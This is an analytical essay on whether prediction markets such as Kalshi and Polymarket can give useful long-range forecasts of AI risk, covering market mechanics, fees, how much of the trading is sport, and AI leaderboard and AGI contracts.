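# Can commercial event markets produce useful long-range forecasts of AI risk?

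## What is an event market, and what would make its AI forecasts useful?

An event market, also called a prediction market, is a venue where people trade contracts on whether a stated event will happen. Each contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, and traders can also take the opposite side, which pays $1 if the event does not happen. People commonly read the price, which lies between $0 and $1, as a probability, so they take a price of 30 cents to mean a 30% chance. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest event markets, list contracts on sport, elections, interest rates and, in much smaller numbers, artificial intelligence. A trustworthy price on the dangers of advanced AI would help anyone who has to prepare for them, but most of those dangers lie years away, and these exchanges do most of their business in contracts that settle within hours or days.

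### One trade, from order to payout

Suppose an exchange lists a contract on whether an AI-run cyberattack will black out a major city before 2030. One trader offers 30 cents for Yes, and another offers 70 cents for No. The offers add up to $1, so the exchange matches them, takes the dollar as collateral and issues one Yes contract and one No contract. Polymarket describes the first trade in any new market this way, using offers of 60 and 40 cents as its example. The exchange holds the dollar until the contract settles, then pays all of it to one of the two traders. The Yes buyer risks 30 cents to gain 70, and the No buyer risks 70 to gain 30.

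Either trader can leave early by selling to somebody else. In an example from Polymarket, a trader buys Yes at 40 cents and sells at 70, for a gain of 75%. The new buyer takes over the claim, but the dollar backing the pair stays locked up. If the contract settles in 2030, nobody can use that collateral for anything else for years. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) describes how the returns that traders forgo during this lock-up can reduce trading and make prices less accurate.

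The Yes and No prices add up to about $1 because traders can profit when they don't. Polymarket lets a trader exchange $1 for a Yes/No pair, or a pair for $1, at any time before settlement. If Yes sold for 30 cents and No for 65, a trader could buy both for 95 cents and exchange them for $1, and that buying would push the prices up. If they sold for 30 and 75 cents, the trader could create pairs for $1 and sell them for $1.05, which would push the prices down. Kalshi treats an offer to buy Yes at 30 cents as an offer to sell No at 70, so it publishes only the offers to buy, and readers can calculate the offers to sell by subtracting those prices from $1.

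An order book lists unfilled offers. In an example from Kalshi's *The Orderbook*, the best offer to buy Yes is 71 cents and the best offer to sell it is 74. The same orders amount to offers to buy No at 26 cents and sell it at 29. Somebody who bought both Yes and No would pay 74 plus 29 cents, or $1.03, and the 3 cents above $1 is the spread. The "probability" a market displays is often not a price at which anyone has traded. Polymarket displays the midpoint between the best offers, or the last trade price if the spread is wider than 10 cents. For a contract that few people trade, the displayed figure may be weeks old.

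Trading volume is the total value of contracts that have changed hands. Open interest is the number of contracts still held and unsettled at a given moment. If a holder sells a hundred Yes contracts to a new owner at 50 cents each, volume rises by $50 but open interest doesn't change, so a few contracts traded many times can produce a large volume. The Pew Research Center's *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde 2026) puts trading volume at $2.7 billion for the 2026 US elections, $8.5 billion for those of 2024, and roughly $3 billion so far for those of 2028. People will evidently trade contracts that settle two years later if the subject is popular enough.

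The resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether a contract pays Yes or No. For the blackout contract, they would have to state what counts as AI-run, how large the city must be, and whose account of the attack is final. Polymarket says that on many of its contracts, someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, others have a set period to challenge it, and an outside system called UMA resolves disputes. Kalshi reserves the power to divide the money between the two sides when missing data leave the outcome unclear, under a rule it filed with its federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The wording of a long-horizon question, one that will settle a year or more from now, has more time to become outdated.

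### Checking prices against outcomes

A market is calibrated if events priced at 20% happen about 20% of the time. Real prices can be systematically off. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that prices for political contracts a week from settlement were too close to 50 cents, so a price of 70 cents corresponded to a chance of roughly 83%.

Good calibration is not enough. Suppose five contracts each trade at 20 cents and one pays out. The prices were perfectly calibrated, but they were the same for the event that happened as for the four that didn't. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, takes this into account (lower is better). If an event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0, the five prices score (0.8² + 4 × 0.2²) / 5 = 0.16. A forecaster who gave 60% to the event that happened and 10% to each of the others would score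 0.04. Forecasting 50% for every event always scores 0.25.

These scores should be read with care when they cover few events. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) scored daily forecasts of the 2024 US presidential race. Four markets without tight betting limits scored between 0.166 and 0.185, and three poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. That gap comes from a single election. A constant forecast of 57% to 59% for Trump would have matched the markets' scores, and a constant 50% would have scored about the same as the models. The study also covers state and Senate races, where Kalshi did well too. Kalshi did worse in 24 House districts whose contracts drew under $250,000 in total, scoring 0.241 against 0.192 for the FiveThirtyEight model.

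Forecasts of rare events are even harder to evaluate. Suppose a danger has a true chance of 1% and a market prices it at 5%. The market's expected Brier score is worse than that of a forecaster who gives the true chance by (0.05 − 0.01)², or 0.0016. Distinguishing that gap from luck at two standard errors would take about a hundred independent, settled questions of this sort, and nobody will have that many about AI catastrophes.

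### Why a price might be a probability

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among many people, and that prices let others act on it without anyone collecting it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise on tin without having to learn why. Likewise, when a trader in an event market knows something relevant, they buy or sell, and the price moves. Hayek allowed that a body of well-chosen experts might do best with scientific knowledge, though choosing them is also a problem. AI risk involves both scattered and scientific knowledge. A company's staff and suppliers know how soon it will finish its next model. Whether a far more capable system would escape human control is closer to a scientific question, and a market's advantage there is less obvious.

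*Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) formally models how traders' beliefs set the price. It assumes cautious traders with logarithmic utility, meaning that each extra dollar matters less the richer one is. A trader with wealth *y* who believes the probability is *q* and faces price *p* then buys *y*(*q* − *p*) / [*p*(1 − *p*)] contracts, where a negative number means a position on No. If three equally rich traders believe the probability is 10%, 20% and 60%, their trades balance at 30 cents, the average belief, because the gaps of −20, −10 and +30 points cancel. If wealth differs, the average is weighted by wealth, so doubling the wealth of the trader who believes 60% raises the price to 37.5 cents.

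Two years earlier, *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2004) had shown how much this depends on the assumptions. In Manski's model, traders care only about expected profit, so each spends a fixed budget entirely on whichever side looks underpriced. Suppose a hundred traders have $1 each and Yes costs 30 cents. Thirty traders can buy 100 Yes contracts, and the other seventy, paying 70 cents each, can buy 100 No contracts, so the market balances. The price shows only that 30% of traders think the chance is above 30%, not how far above or below it their beliefs are. In general, at a price of *p*, the average belief can lie anywhere between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*², or between 9% and 51% when the price is 30 cents.

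Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied that this was a worst case. They calculated that when traders' beliefs are spread over ten percentage points and traders are ordinarily cautious about risk, the price usually differs from the average belief by a point or less. They also found that market prices for American football games stayed close to the average probability stated by about 1,300 players per game in a free contest. *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), from the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argued instead that the price doesn't need to equal the average belief, so long as it predicts the event well.

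That second answer works well for elections, where forecasts can be checked against outcomes. It is much weaker for a question about 2035, where there is no track record and we have to rely more on theory. The theory is also least reliable for this kind of question. Wolfers and Zitzewitz themselves warned about prices near $0 or $1, widely dispersed beliefs and constrained trading, and a contract on an AI catastrophe is likely to combine all three. Manski noted that a price near zero confines the average belief to a narrow range, which is true in percentage points. But by the same formula, a price of 5 cents allows an average belief anywhere from 0.25% to 9.75%, a nearly fortyfold range, and for a catastrophe the ratio matters. Even for monthly inflation figures, *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (Angelini, 2026) attaches caveats about fees, attitudes to risk and thin trading before reading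 Kalshi's prices as probabilities.

### Commercial exchanges and their alternatives

A commercial exchange is an event market run for profit, and it chooses its contracts largely for the trading they attract. Two examples are Kalshi, which the CFTC regulates, and Polymarket, which settles its trades on a blockchain. Both earn trading fees, which gives them reason to favour popular bets. An essay in the magazine Asterisk (2026), whose author runs a forecasting company, estimates that sport makes up about 90% of Kalshi's trading volume. Sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up over 80% of Polymarket's. Volume on the two exchanges doubled between May and July 2026, and *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026) attributes most of the rise to sport.

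Metaculus is a forecasting website where users enter probabilities without betting. The site combines these forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones, and uses a scoring rule that rewards honest answers. Metaculus says it is not a prediction market. Manifold is one, but its currency, mana, is play money that Manifold does not exchange for cash, and any user can write a question. Neither site needs its questions to bring in trading fees, and neither ties up users' savings, but they also lack the incentive of real money. Crane and Strumpf found that on Kalshi's 2024 election contracts, people with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of volume, and the politics of their home areas did not predict which side they took. Casual traders therefore had little influence on prices there. It is unclear whether such frequent traders will bother with a small AI contract that settles in 2032.

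### What there is to ask about AI

Long-range questions about AI risk fall into three kinds. The first kind is about what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, such as Metaculus's often-cited question on when artificial general intelligence will arrive. The second is about what companies and governments will do, such as whether a developer will halt a training run or a legislature will require licences. The third is about harms, from an expensive cyberattack to human extinction.

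Questions tend to be harder to settle and trade the closer they come to the outcomes people fear. Anyone can look up a benchmark score, but settling a question about harm requires someone to establish that AI caused it, and no trader could collect a payout after human extinction. Milestones are easier to price, but inferring risk from them also requires the probability of disaster once the milestone is reached, which the milestone contract doesn't measure. If traders give a milestone a 60% chance, and the chance of disaster once it is reached is 5%, the risk by that route is 3%. Raising the milestone's probability to 80% raises the risk only to 4%, whereas keeping it at 60% and raising the chance of disaster from 5% to 20% raises the risk to 12%.

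### Four tests of usefulness

A market price helps forecast AI risk only if the contract's question bears on that risk. Asterisk points out that Kalshi's contracts on the week's best AI model settle on a leaderboard of user votes. Even if traders priced these contracts perfectly, the prices would carry little information about danger.

The forecast also has to be more accurate than alternatives that are easy to obtain. In Angelini's inflation study, for example, forecasts drawn from Kalshi prices had a typical error of 0.169 percentage points, compared with 0.331 for repeating the previous month's figure. For AI, the alternatives include a trend line, a survey of experts, the Metaculus forecast and an estimate from a chatbot.

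The price must also be expensive to distort, since AI companies and their critics both have reasons to want a particular number in the news. *Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that a few trades can move the price substantially when an order book is thin. Suppose traders are offering only 20,000 Yes contracts between 5 and 15 cents, at an average of 10. A buyer could then triple the apparent risk for $2,000, until somebody decides it is worthwhile to trade the other way. Outsiders may struggle to tell whether someone has manipulated the price. In 2024 the economist Rajiv Sethi suggested that manipulation probably explained Polymarket's high price on Trump, but he withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, once the trader's identity and motive were known.

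Finally, the forecast must be able to inform a decision. If a $1 billion precaution would fully prevent a $50 billion loss, it is worth buying whenever the chance of that loss exceeds 2%. Mistaking a 1% chance for a 5% chance would therefore change the decision, but the same four-point error at 30% would not. The forecast must also reach someone with the power to decide. In 2021 Kalshi listed weekly contracts on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, the sort of question experts had asked for. The contracts averaged $8,000 in trading each, and the Asterisk essay found no sign that any hospital system or disease agency had used them.

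## Do trading fees push informative questions aside?

Kalshi charges a fee when customers trade but not when a contract settles. Someone who bets on a different game every day pays a fee every day, while someone who buys a contract on 2030 and waits for the outcome pays once. Kalshi therefore has a reason to prefer the daily bettor. That doesn't prove that sport has crowded out questions about AI or pandemics. Perhaps few people wanted to trade on those questions, and fees from sports bets may help to keep them listed.

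### What an exchange earns from a trade

Kalshi's general fee, in dollars, is

0.07 × *C* × *P* × (1 − *P*)

where *C* is the number of contracts and *P* is the price of one contract in dollars. An older filing by Kalshi with the CFTC gives this formula and rounds the result up to the next cent. InGame (2026), a news site about betting, checked the main exchanges' fees on 1 September 2026 and listed the same formula. It applies to takers, the traders who accept an offer already waiting in the order book. Makers, who placed the waiting offers, pay a quarter as much, and according to Kalshi's *Fees* they pay only in some markets.

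Suppose a trader buys 100 contracts at 50 cents each, for $50. Kalshi's fee is 0.07 × 100 × 0.5 × 0.5, or $1.75. If the contracts settle in four years and the trader holds them until then, Kalshi collects only that $1.75. A trader who instead spends $50 every day on 50-cent contracts that settle the same day would pay about $2,555 in fees over the four years.

The $639 total depends on a bettor staking $50 every day. Each day's fee is 3.5% of the stake, so a bettor who only breaks even before fees has to keep adding money. Someone who started with $50, staked whatever was left each day and never added more would pay, on average, about $50 in total, because fees would eventually use up the whole $50. Fast-settling contracts are therefore lucrative for Kalshi only if customers keep making deposits.

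Long-dated contracts can also earn more than one fee, since Kalshi charges again whenever a holder sells to somebody else. Contracts on the 2028 US elections, for example, already trade heavily. Fee income depends on how often people trade, though, and a distant settlement date removes one of the main reasons to trade again, which is getting your money back from a settled contract.

Under the formula, the exchange also earns less per contract on unlikely events. A hundred contracts at 5 cents bring in 34 cents in fees, about a fifth of what they would at 50 cents. The fee is still high for a Yes buyer, at nearly 7% of the $5 staked, but it is less than 0.4% of a No buyer's $95.

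Kalshi's rewards for trading had a similar bias. From 2023 it paid traders out of a fixed pool according to their share of a market's volume. The reward periods lasted at most 31 days, and only trades priced between 3 and 97 cents counted, so trades on a danger priced at 1% didn't qualify. According to BigGo Finance's *Kalshi to End Volume Rewards as CFTC Reviews $5 Billion in Ether* (2026), Kalshi told the CFTC in September that it would end the programme, without giving a reason.

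Polymarket's US exchange replaces the 0.07 in the formula with 0.05 and charges makers nothing. Its global exchange charged no trading fees through most of 2025 but now sets rates by category. According to InGame, the highest fee per contract is 0.75 cents for sport, 1 cent for politics and 1.8 cents for cryptocurrency, while geopolitics is still free. Polymarket therefore earns less from a sports trade than from a political trade at the same price, but sport is attractive to it because people trade it so much.

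### How much of the business is sport?

O'Boyle (2026), in *Kalshi Fee Revenue In 2025 Was $263.5 Million*, applied Kalshi's fee formula to its published trades. Sport accounted for $234.6 million of the year's taker fees, or 89%. Most of the remaining $28.9 million came from elections and Federal Reserve decisions. Fees have since grown sharply. The trade publication SGI Europe puts them at $137.9 million for Kalshi and $28.1 million for Polymarket in May 2026 alone. Tupikova (2026), in *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday*, reported Kalshi fees of $18.2 million and $17.6 million on the two days of one September weekend, which together exceed the fees from its non-sport contracts in all of 2025.

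Sport's share of trading volume is in dispute, mostly because of parlays. A parlay combines several outcomes into one bet that pays only if all of them happen. Kalshi classifies parlays as "exotics" instead of sport in its data. In May 2026 Kalshi's general counsel, Rick Heaslip, said sport made up "something like 70%" of volume and that the share was falling. The newsletter article *Is Sports Now Only 70% Of Kalshi's Volume?* checked this against trading in the 30 days to 12 May. The sports category made up 61% of volume and parlays 26%. Nearly all parlays are on sport, so its true share was about 87%.

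A month later Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, also said sport's share was declining, citing data that put it at 53% for one week. SGI Europe added the parlays back in and got 85%. It had also checked the 100 available rows of data on exotics, and all of them derived from sport. For the football weekend of 12–13 September, Ramsey and Gouker (2026), in *Parlays Propel Kalshi To Back-To-Back Volume Records To Open Football Season*, counted 29% of volume in sport and 61% in parlays. So the lower figures result from labelling parlays as a separate category, and sport makes up 85% to 90% of Kalshi's volume when they are included.

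However, volume is a poor measure. Published figures for Kalshi count each contract at its full $1 payout, whatever the buyer paid, so someone who stakes $1 to win $99 adds $100 to volume. On the record Saturday that Tupikova describes, long-shot parlays made up about $1.1 billion of the $3.01 billion in volume, or 38%, on stakes of only $4.1 million. Fees are less distorted because the formula charges little for long shots. In 2025, parlays produced $948 million of Kalshi's volume but only $3.7 million of its fees. Sport's 89% share of fees is therefore more reliable than its share of volume, though it is also slightly inflated because sports contracts tend to trade nearer 50 cents, where the fee is highest.

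Kalshi's cryptocurrency trading has also raised doubts. Kalshi lists perpetual futures, which track the price of an asset and never expire. An analyst noticed that its perpetual futures on Ether, a cryptocurrency, had about $539 million of trading in a single day, against open interest of only $3.1 million. BigGo Finance reports that the CFTC has reviewed more than $5 billion of trades in suspiciously regular sizes. Kalshi denies that anyone was trading with themselves to inflate the figures, and says the pattern arises because it pays firms to keep offers in the order book. Under either explanation, record monthly volume is not evidence of record forecasting activity.

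*Sports trading dominates on Kalshi, while Polymarket trading is more varied* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that, through April, sports made up a smaller share of trading on Polymarket than on Kalshi. But much of Polymarket's other trading was on cryptocurrency prices and elections.

### Three explanations for the same mix

Sport's dominance could mean at least three things for informative contracts. It may displace them by taking traders, money and staff time that they would otherwise get. It may support them by paying for the exchange and bringing in people who later trade other things. Or demand for them may always have been small, and sport grew without affecting them.

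Sports contracts can't displace others by using up listings, because listings are practically unlimited. Kalshi's data for that September football weekend include 2.16 million parlay combinations. An exchange in the US can list a contract by certifying to the CFTC that it complies with the law. In August, the head of a rival exchange complained that US exchanges had done this 2,500 times since January 2025 without being opposed once (Tupikova, 2026, *Polymarket Opens Parlays to Everyone as Kalshi Starts Charging Makers*).

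Professional traders' money is scarcer, and Kalshi uses its fees to direct it. On 21 August 2026, just before the National Football League season started, Kalshi began charging makers on parlays but exempted parlays on unrelated events in the league. Tupikova interprets the exemption as a way to attract professional traders' offers to football, where Kalshi expected the most trading. A firm that puts capital behind football parlays has less available for a contract on AI policy.

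Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, made a broader criticism in February 2026, writing that prediction markets had embraced bets with "dopamine value" and no lasting value to society, as quoted in The Block's *Polymarket investor Vitalik Buterin says prediction markets need to stop catering to 'dumb opinions'*. He starts from the fact that informed traders can profit only if somebody else loses. An account in MyToken lists three kinds of loser: naive traders, sponsors who accept losses to obtain information, and hedgers who accept losses in return for insurance. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, Buterin wrote that a platform that relies on naive traders has "the incentive to seek out traders with dumb opinions" and to build its brand around them.

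In November 2026 the New York City Council released preliminary findings that individual accounts had highly disproportionate net losses compared with institutional ones (Gouker, 2026, *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?*). That fits Buterin's description of the business, but it doesn't show that the business has made other contracts worse.

**Sponsorship.** Those losses could also be useful, since they attract professionals who correct prices. Dan Schwarz, who wrote the Asterisk essay on the usefulness of these markets, notes that Google filled its 2005 internal prediction market with entertaining questions to attract employees. He did the same when he set up its successor in 2020. Similarly, someone who opens a Kalshi account to trade on football might later trade a contract on a new law, and a firm that builds software to price football contracts might use it on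 other contracts. Kalshi has said it will use the $1 billion it raised in May 2026 to expand among hedge funds, asset managers and insurers, who are more likely customers for serious questions.

Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish argue in Works in Progress' *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (2024) that demand for these markets is small. They divide traders in any market into savers, gamblers and "sharps", meaning professionals and skilled amateurs who profit from better analysis.

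Savers have no reason to put their money in event markets. A diversified holding of shares can grow because companies produce things, but in an event market one trader's gain is another's loss, and after fees, traders as a group lose money. Even if the exchange paid interest, savers could earn interest elsewhere without betting.

These markets do attract gamblers, but gamblers prefer bets that settle quickly. In late March 2024, Whitaker and Mazlish found £5,190 staked on who would win Wimbledon that summer, and £227,421 on a match then being played in a minor tournament in Naples, which featured nobody ranked above 87th in the world. Even for the 2020 US presidential election, 42% of pre-election trading took place in the final week.

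Sharps go where the other two groups have put money. A 1% advantage in a billion-dollar market is worth $10 million, twice as much as a 10% advantage in a $50 million market. If only sharps are present, each has to wonder why another expert would take the opposite side, and many will decline to trade. Thin markets aren't worth correcting either. If a contract costs 50 cents, a trader thinks it is worth 60, and $100 of buying would push the price to 60, the trader would expect to earn only about $9 for all the research.

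Options and foreign currency markets thrive on skilled traders trading with one another, but Whitaker and Mazlish argue that many of those traders are hedging. An airline, for example, will accept an expected loss to protect itself against expensive fuel. They doubt that many businesses want to hedge against a particular law or invention, rather than its effect on share prices or interest rates, which existing financial products cover.

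Whitaker and Mazlish did not expect prediction markets to grow much beyond their 2024 size, and they were badly wrong. In a single week of June 2026, Kalshi's trading volume exceeded its total for 2023. They predicted much better where the demand would be, since the growth came from gamblers and from events that settle within hours.

### Kalshi before and after sport

Kalshi opened in July 2021. According to SGI Europe, it listed its first sports contracts in December 2024, and heavy trading in them began with the Super Bowl in February 2025. So for more than three years, Kalshi had no sports contracts that could push other questions aside or help fund them.

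Informative contracts did poorly in those years. Asterisk reports that the COVID-19 contracts of 2021, which averaged $8,000 in trading, had several large misses. For example, a week before the Omicron variant hit, traders gave a 3% chance that Germany would pass 35,000 cases by late December, and it did. A single miss proves little, since events priced at 3% should sometimes happen, but there was little reason to trust a price based on so little trading.

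Kalshi had no thriving market in informative questions for sport to displace. By May 2024, only ten of its contracts had more than $100,000 in volume, and the three most popular were on US interest rates, which people could already trade through ordinary futures. Kalshi's home page at the time mostly featured questions that would settle at the end of the year, according to Whitaker and Mazlish. Hardly anyone traded these fairly slow questions, even though Kalshi gave them its best advertising space.

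But the years before 2025 are only a rough control. Kalshi was small then, and everything on a small exchange has low volume. The law also kept it from listing elections, which might have attracted more customers. So we can't learn from those years how much people would trade informative contracts on an exchange that was as well known as Kalshi is now but had no sports.

O'Boyle (2025), in *Kalshi More Reliant On Sports Than DraftKings Or FanDuel, Data Shows*, analysed the trades that Kalshi reported from 25 February to 17 May 2025. Sport made up around a tenth of volume for the first 21 days, and 75% from 18 March, when Kalshi opened contracts on single games of a college basketball tournament. Its share for the whole period was 70%.

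We can use those three percentages to estimate how non-sport trading changed. If *A* is the volume before 18 March and *B* is the volume afterwards, then 0.1*A* + 0.75*B* = 0.7(*A* + *B*), so *A* is a twelfth of *B*. Non-sport volume was 0.9*A* over 21 days and 0.25*B* over the remaining 60 days with data, which is a rise of about 17% per day. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true change could be anything from a fall of nearly 10% to a rise of about half. But if traders had been abandoning other contracts for basketball in large numbers, non-sport volume should have fallen by much more than 10%.

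The full-year figures support this. SGI Europe reports that the research firm Sacra estimated Kalshi's annual revenue rate at $25 million in December 2024. Non-sport contracts alone earned $28.9 million in fees in 2025, about as much as the whole company had been earning before it added sport. O'Boyle found that non-sport contracts grew during the year, though far more slowly than sport did.

This is fairly good evidence against a sudden loss of traders, but slower kinds of displacement would be harder to detect. If Kalshi's staff spend their time on football parlays instead of writing careful questions about AI, some AI contracts will never be created, and their absence won't appear in trading records.

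### The Asterisk census

The most thorough attempt to count informative contracts is in the Asterisk essay. Schwarz started with about 194,000 contracts, made up of all those on Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to early March 2026 and a sample of older ones from Kalshi. Removing categories that Schwarz considered never useful, such as sport, cryptocurrency prices, entertainment and weather, left 13,500. Software from Schwarz's company then sorted these by the kind of benefit they might provide, and Schwarz adjusted the criteria until the results looked right. That left 6,797 potentially useful contracts, or 3.5% of the original set. Of these, 5,703 had settled and 1,094 were still trading.

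Four of the five categories account for most of them:

| Possible use | Contracts | Total volume | Median volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring risks, such as wars and epidemics | 2,821 | $3.8 billion | $82,000 |
| Forecasting policy, such as tariffs and bans | 1,710 | $1.42 billion | $30,000 (in 2025) |
| Interpreting news through its effect on the economy | 1,647 | $1.25 billion | $13,000 (end of 2025) |
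| Checking leaders' claims | 184 | $173 million | $44,200 |

The fifth category, new information about subjects such as technology, includes some dozens of contracts on AI.

These totals are less impressive when broken down. Interest rates, which futures markets already forecast, account for 85% of the volume in the economic group. Three subjects (a government shutdown, a possible nominee to chair the Federal Reserve and a ban on TikTok) make up 47% of the policy volume. About two-thirds of the trading on leaders' claims was speculation about the files on Jeffrey Epstein. The "useful" label is also the judgement of one person, Schwarz, who now sells AI forecasts that compete with these markets. Other people would classify the contracts differently, perhaps counting some of the weather contracts as useful.

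Schwarz is most positive about risk monitoring, particularly of wars. During the 2026 Iran war, energy traders and shipping companies had a clear use for the prices, and newspapers quoted them. But Schwarz found no case in which a market was the source of a story. A subject apparently has to be big news before enough people will trade it. This is a serious limitation if markets are meant to give early warning of an AI danger that the public hasn't yet noticed.

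Trading in useful contracts peaked at $534 million a month around the 2024 US election and has since fallen 13%, to about $466 million. Total trading on the two exchanges rose from $4.7 billion in November 2024 to $26 billion in May 2026 and $53 billion in July, by Radde's figures. Useful contracts therefore fell from more than a tenth of all trading to less than 2%, almost entirely because other trading grew.

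The median useful contract fared worse, with its volume falling from $81,000 to $42,000. The average volume per contract fell too, from $2.3 million to $1 million. Dividing the monthly totals by these averages gives about 230 new contracts a month at the peak and 470 more recently. So the exchanges were listing roughly twice as many useful contracts, with slightly less money spread across all of them. The fall in the median doesn't show that informative questions were being displaced, because the exchanges were listing more of them than people wanted to trade.

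Two features of the data exaggerate the decline. The starting point was unusually high, because November 2024 included $400 million of betting on Donald Trump's inauguration and $327 million on Romania's annulled presidential election. The census also assigns all of a contract's volume to the month in which the exchange created it. Contracts created in early 2026 had only a few weeks to attract traders before the count ended, while many from 2024 had already run their full term. This affects long-dated contracts most. The safest reading is that useful trading has been flat since late 2024, while trading in almost everything else has grown rapidly.

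### Where volume went with accuracy

Lower volume is a problem only if it makes prices less accurate, which Asterisk also tested. Schwarz compared outcomes with prices 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement, using the Brier score and a measure of calibration. Because some questions are harder than others, Schwarz followed similar contracts on the same exchange over time.

For contracts that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, higher volume was associated with greater accuracy. This was true on both exchanges, and whether or not Schwarz considered the contracts useful. For shorter contracts, the relationship was not statistically significant. Schwarz suggests that the busiest short contracts may attract poorly informed traders because they are entertaining, and that experts need time to arrive. Some high-volume contracts may also have only a few traders making large bets.

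The accuracy of useful contracts improved until early 2025 and then stopped improving. It may have declined slightly since then, but the decline isn't statistically significant.

For forecasts of AI risk, the result for longer contracts matters most. If more trading improves the accuracy of prices over several months, useful contracts whose volume stays flat miss out on that improvement, even if people bet billions on football. But the result is only a correlation. Heavily traded subjects also get more news coverage and polling, which would make their prices more accurate even if the extra trading contributed nothing. Also, 90 days is much shorter than the horizon of a question about 2035.

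### Are fees the cause?

Polymarket's history is a partial test of whether fees cause this mix. Its global exchange charged no trading fees through most of 2025, yet sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections made up over 80% of volume in a census that ran from 2024 to early 2026. Customers evidently prefer these bets even when the exchange earns no fee from them, so it is hard to argue that the fee formula is what keeps people away from informative contracts. Commercial motives could still play a part, because a company can chase volume to impress investors or to build a customer base that it will charge later.

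Polymarket's current fees also provide the best evidence of sponsorship. Geopolitics is the largest category of risk monitoring in the census, and Polymarket charges no fees to trade it on the global exchange. Fees from sport and cryptocurrency presumably help pay for running those contracts. But geopolitical contracts are popular and bring Polymarket press coverage, while a contract on AI safety standards in 2032 might attract neither traders nor press.

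Relying on trading fees would be a problem even without sports markets. Mansour says that 80% of Kalshi's users never trade, according to SGI Europe. Those users pay no trading fees, however much they learn from the prices. An exchange that relies on these fees earns money from a forecast only when people want to bet on the question, and many of the most important questions about AI will have far more interested readers than willing traders.

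The evidence suggests that informative contracts are thinly traded mainly because demand for them is small. They were thinly traded before the exchanges added sports contracts, their volume held steady afterwards, and the exchanges have since listed more of them without attracting more money. Displacement and sponsorship could both still be happening on a smaller scale and roughly cancelling out, since displacement would lower the volume of informative contracts and sponsorship would raise it.

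Comparing US states could separate these two effects. Robinhood, a brokerage that sells Kalshi's contracts, restricts sports contracts in Maryland, New Jersey and Nevada, according to InGame. If sport brings in people who go on to trade other things, non-sport trading per resident should be lower in those three states than in similar ones. If sport absorbs money that would otherwise go to other contracts, non-sport trading per existing customer should be higher there. Crane and Strumpf's election study already used data on where Kalshi's traders live, so researchers could probably make the comparison if the companies shared their data.

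## What do the AI contracts ask, and how much money stands behind them?

By 27 April 2026, trading in the contracts that Polymarket labels as AI had reached $563 million, according to Struct's *Ai Markets*, a page that tracks the exchange's data. Very little of the most active trading concerned risk. Of the 24 contracts at the top of the list, 17 were about models' places or scores on a leaderboard, and six were about which company would have the highest stock market value, with candidates that included the oil company Saudi Aramco. The remaining contract was about whether the US would enact an AI safety bill before 2027, which traders priced at 28%. All but two of the 24 had deadlines before the end of June, and none ran past December.

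### Leaderboard contracts

The most heavily traded AI contracts are on which company or model will rank first at the end of the month. Both exchanges use the text leaderboard of Arena, a website where users compare models' answers. PolymarketScan's *Which company has best AI model end of 2025?* counted $31.1 million of trading on Polymarket's December 2025 contract shortly before it settled. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) puts the final total at $36.3 million, the highest for any month since at least August 2025. Trading volume has since dropped. Polymarket's fell from $22.5 million for February 2026 to $4.2 million for October, and Kalshi's fell from $3.2 million to $97,000.

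Some of this trading probably added very little information. In the December 2025 event, the contract on Microsoft drew the most volume, at $8.7 million, even though its price had fallen to 0.1 cents. The contract on Google, the near-certain winner, drew $4.2 million. Traders may have been buying No on Microsoft at 99 cents or more to collect a small, almost safe return.

The contracts depend on users' votes, which carry little information about danger, and they settle on how companies' models rank against each other. If every company's models became far more capable, the same company could still rank first, and the contract would settle the same way.

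Kalshi and Polymarket can settle contracts on the same leaderboard differently because each Kalshi contract names a model, while each Polymarket contract names a company. In July, September and October 2026, none of the models Kalshi listed finished first, so all its contracts for those months settled No. Polymarket paid out on Anthropic in July and September and on Google in October. For December, Kalshi will check the leaderboard at 10 a.m. New York time and Polymarket at noon. If two companies are still tied after Polymarket compares their scores, it chooses the winner by alphabetical order.

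These rules are arbitrary in places, but they are clear, and an exchange can apply them by checking a web page. Contracts that relate more directly to AI risk are much harder to word.

### Contracts on artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that is about as capable as a person at most intellectual work. Kalshi's AGI contracts have some of the most distant deadlines of any AI contracts. Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet, offers Kalshi's contracts. In April 2026, its page *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* showed prices of 15 cents for "before 2027", 26 cents for "before 2028" and 44 cents for "before 2030". By June the "before 2030" price had risen to 46 cents, and Solflare's *Big Tech & Business* gave a total volume of about $810,000 across all the deadlines.

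Polymarket's contract on an announcement before 2027 was much smaller. In June, Struct recorded $78,000 in volume from 504 traders, and $71 in fees. The 25 most recent trades it listed covered about six days and totaled roughly $276, and the largest was $104. Another Struct page shows that the equivalent contract for 2025 had reached $358,000 by the time it expired. By contrast, the technology news site The Information reported in *When Will We Reach AGI* that bets on the latest OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million in a single week.

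The title of Kalshi's contract refers to OpenAI *achieving* AGI, but the contract pays if OpenAI *announces* that it has done so, and Kalshi uses OpenAI as the source. OpenAI could announce AGI early for publicity, or build it and avoid the term. If another company achieved AGI first, the contract could still settle No. The price is therefore a forecast of whether OpenAI will announce AGI, and is informative about the technology only to the extent that OpenAI's announcements track technical progress.

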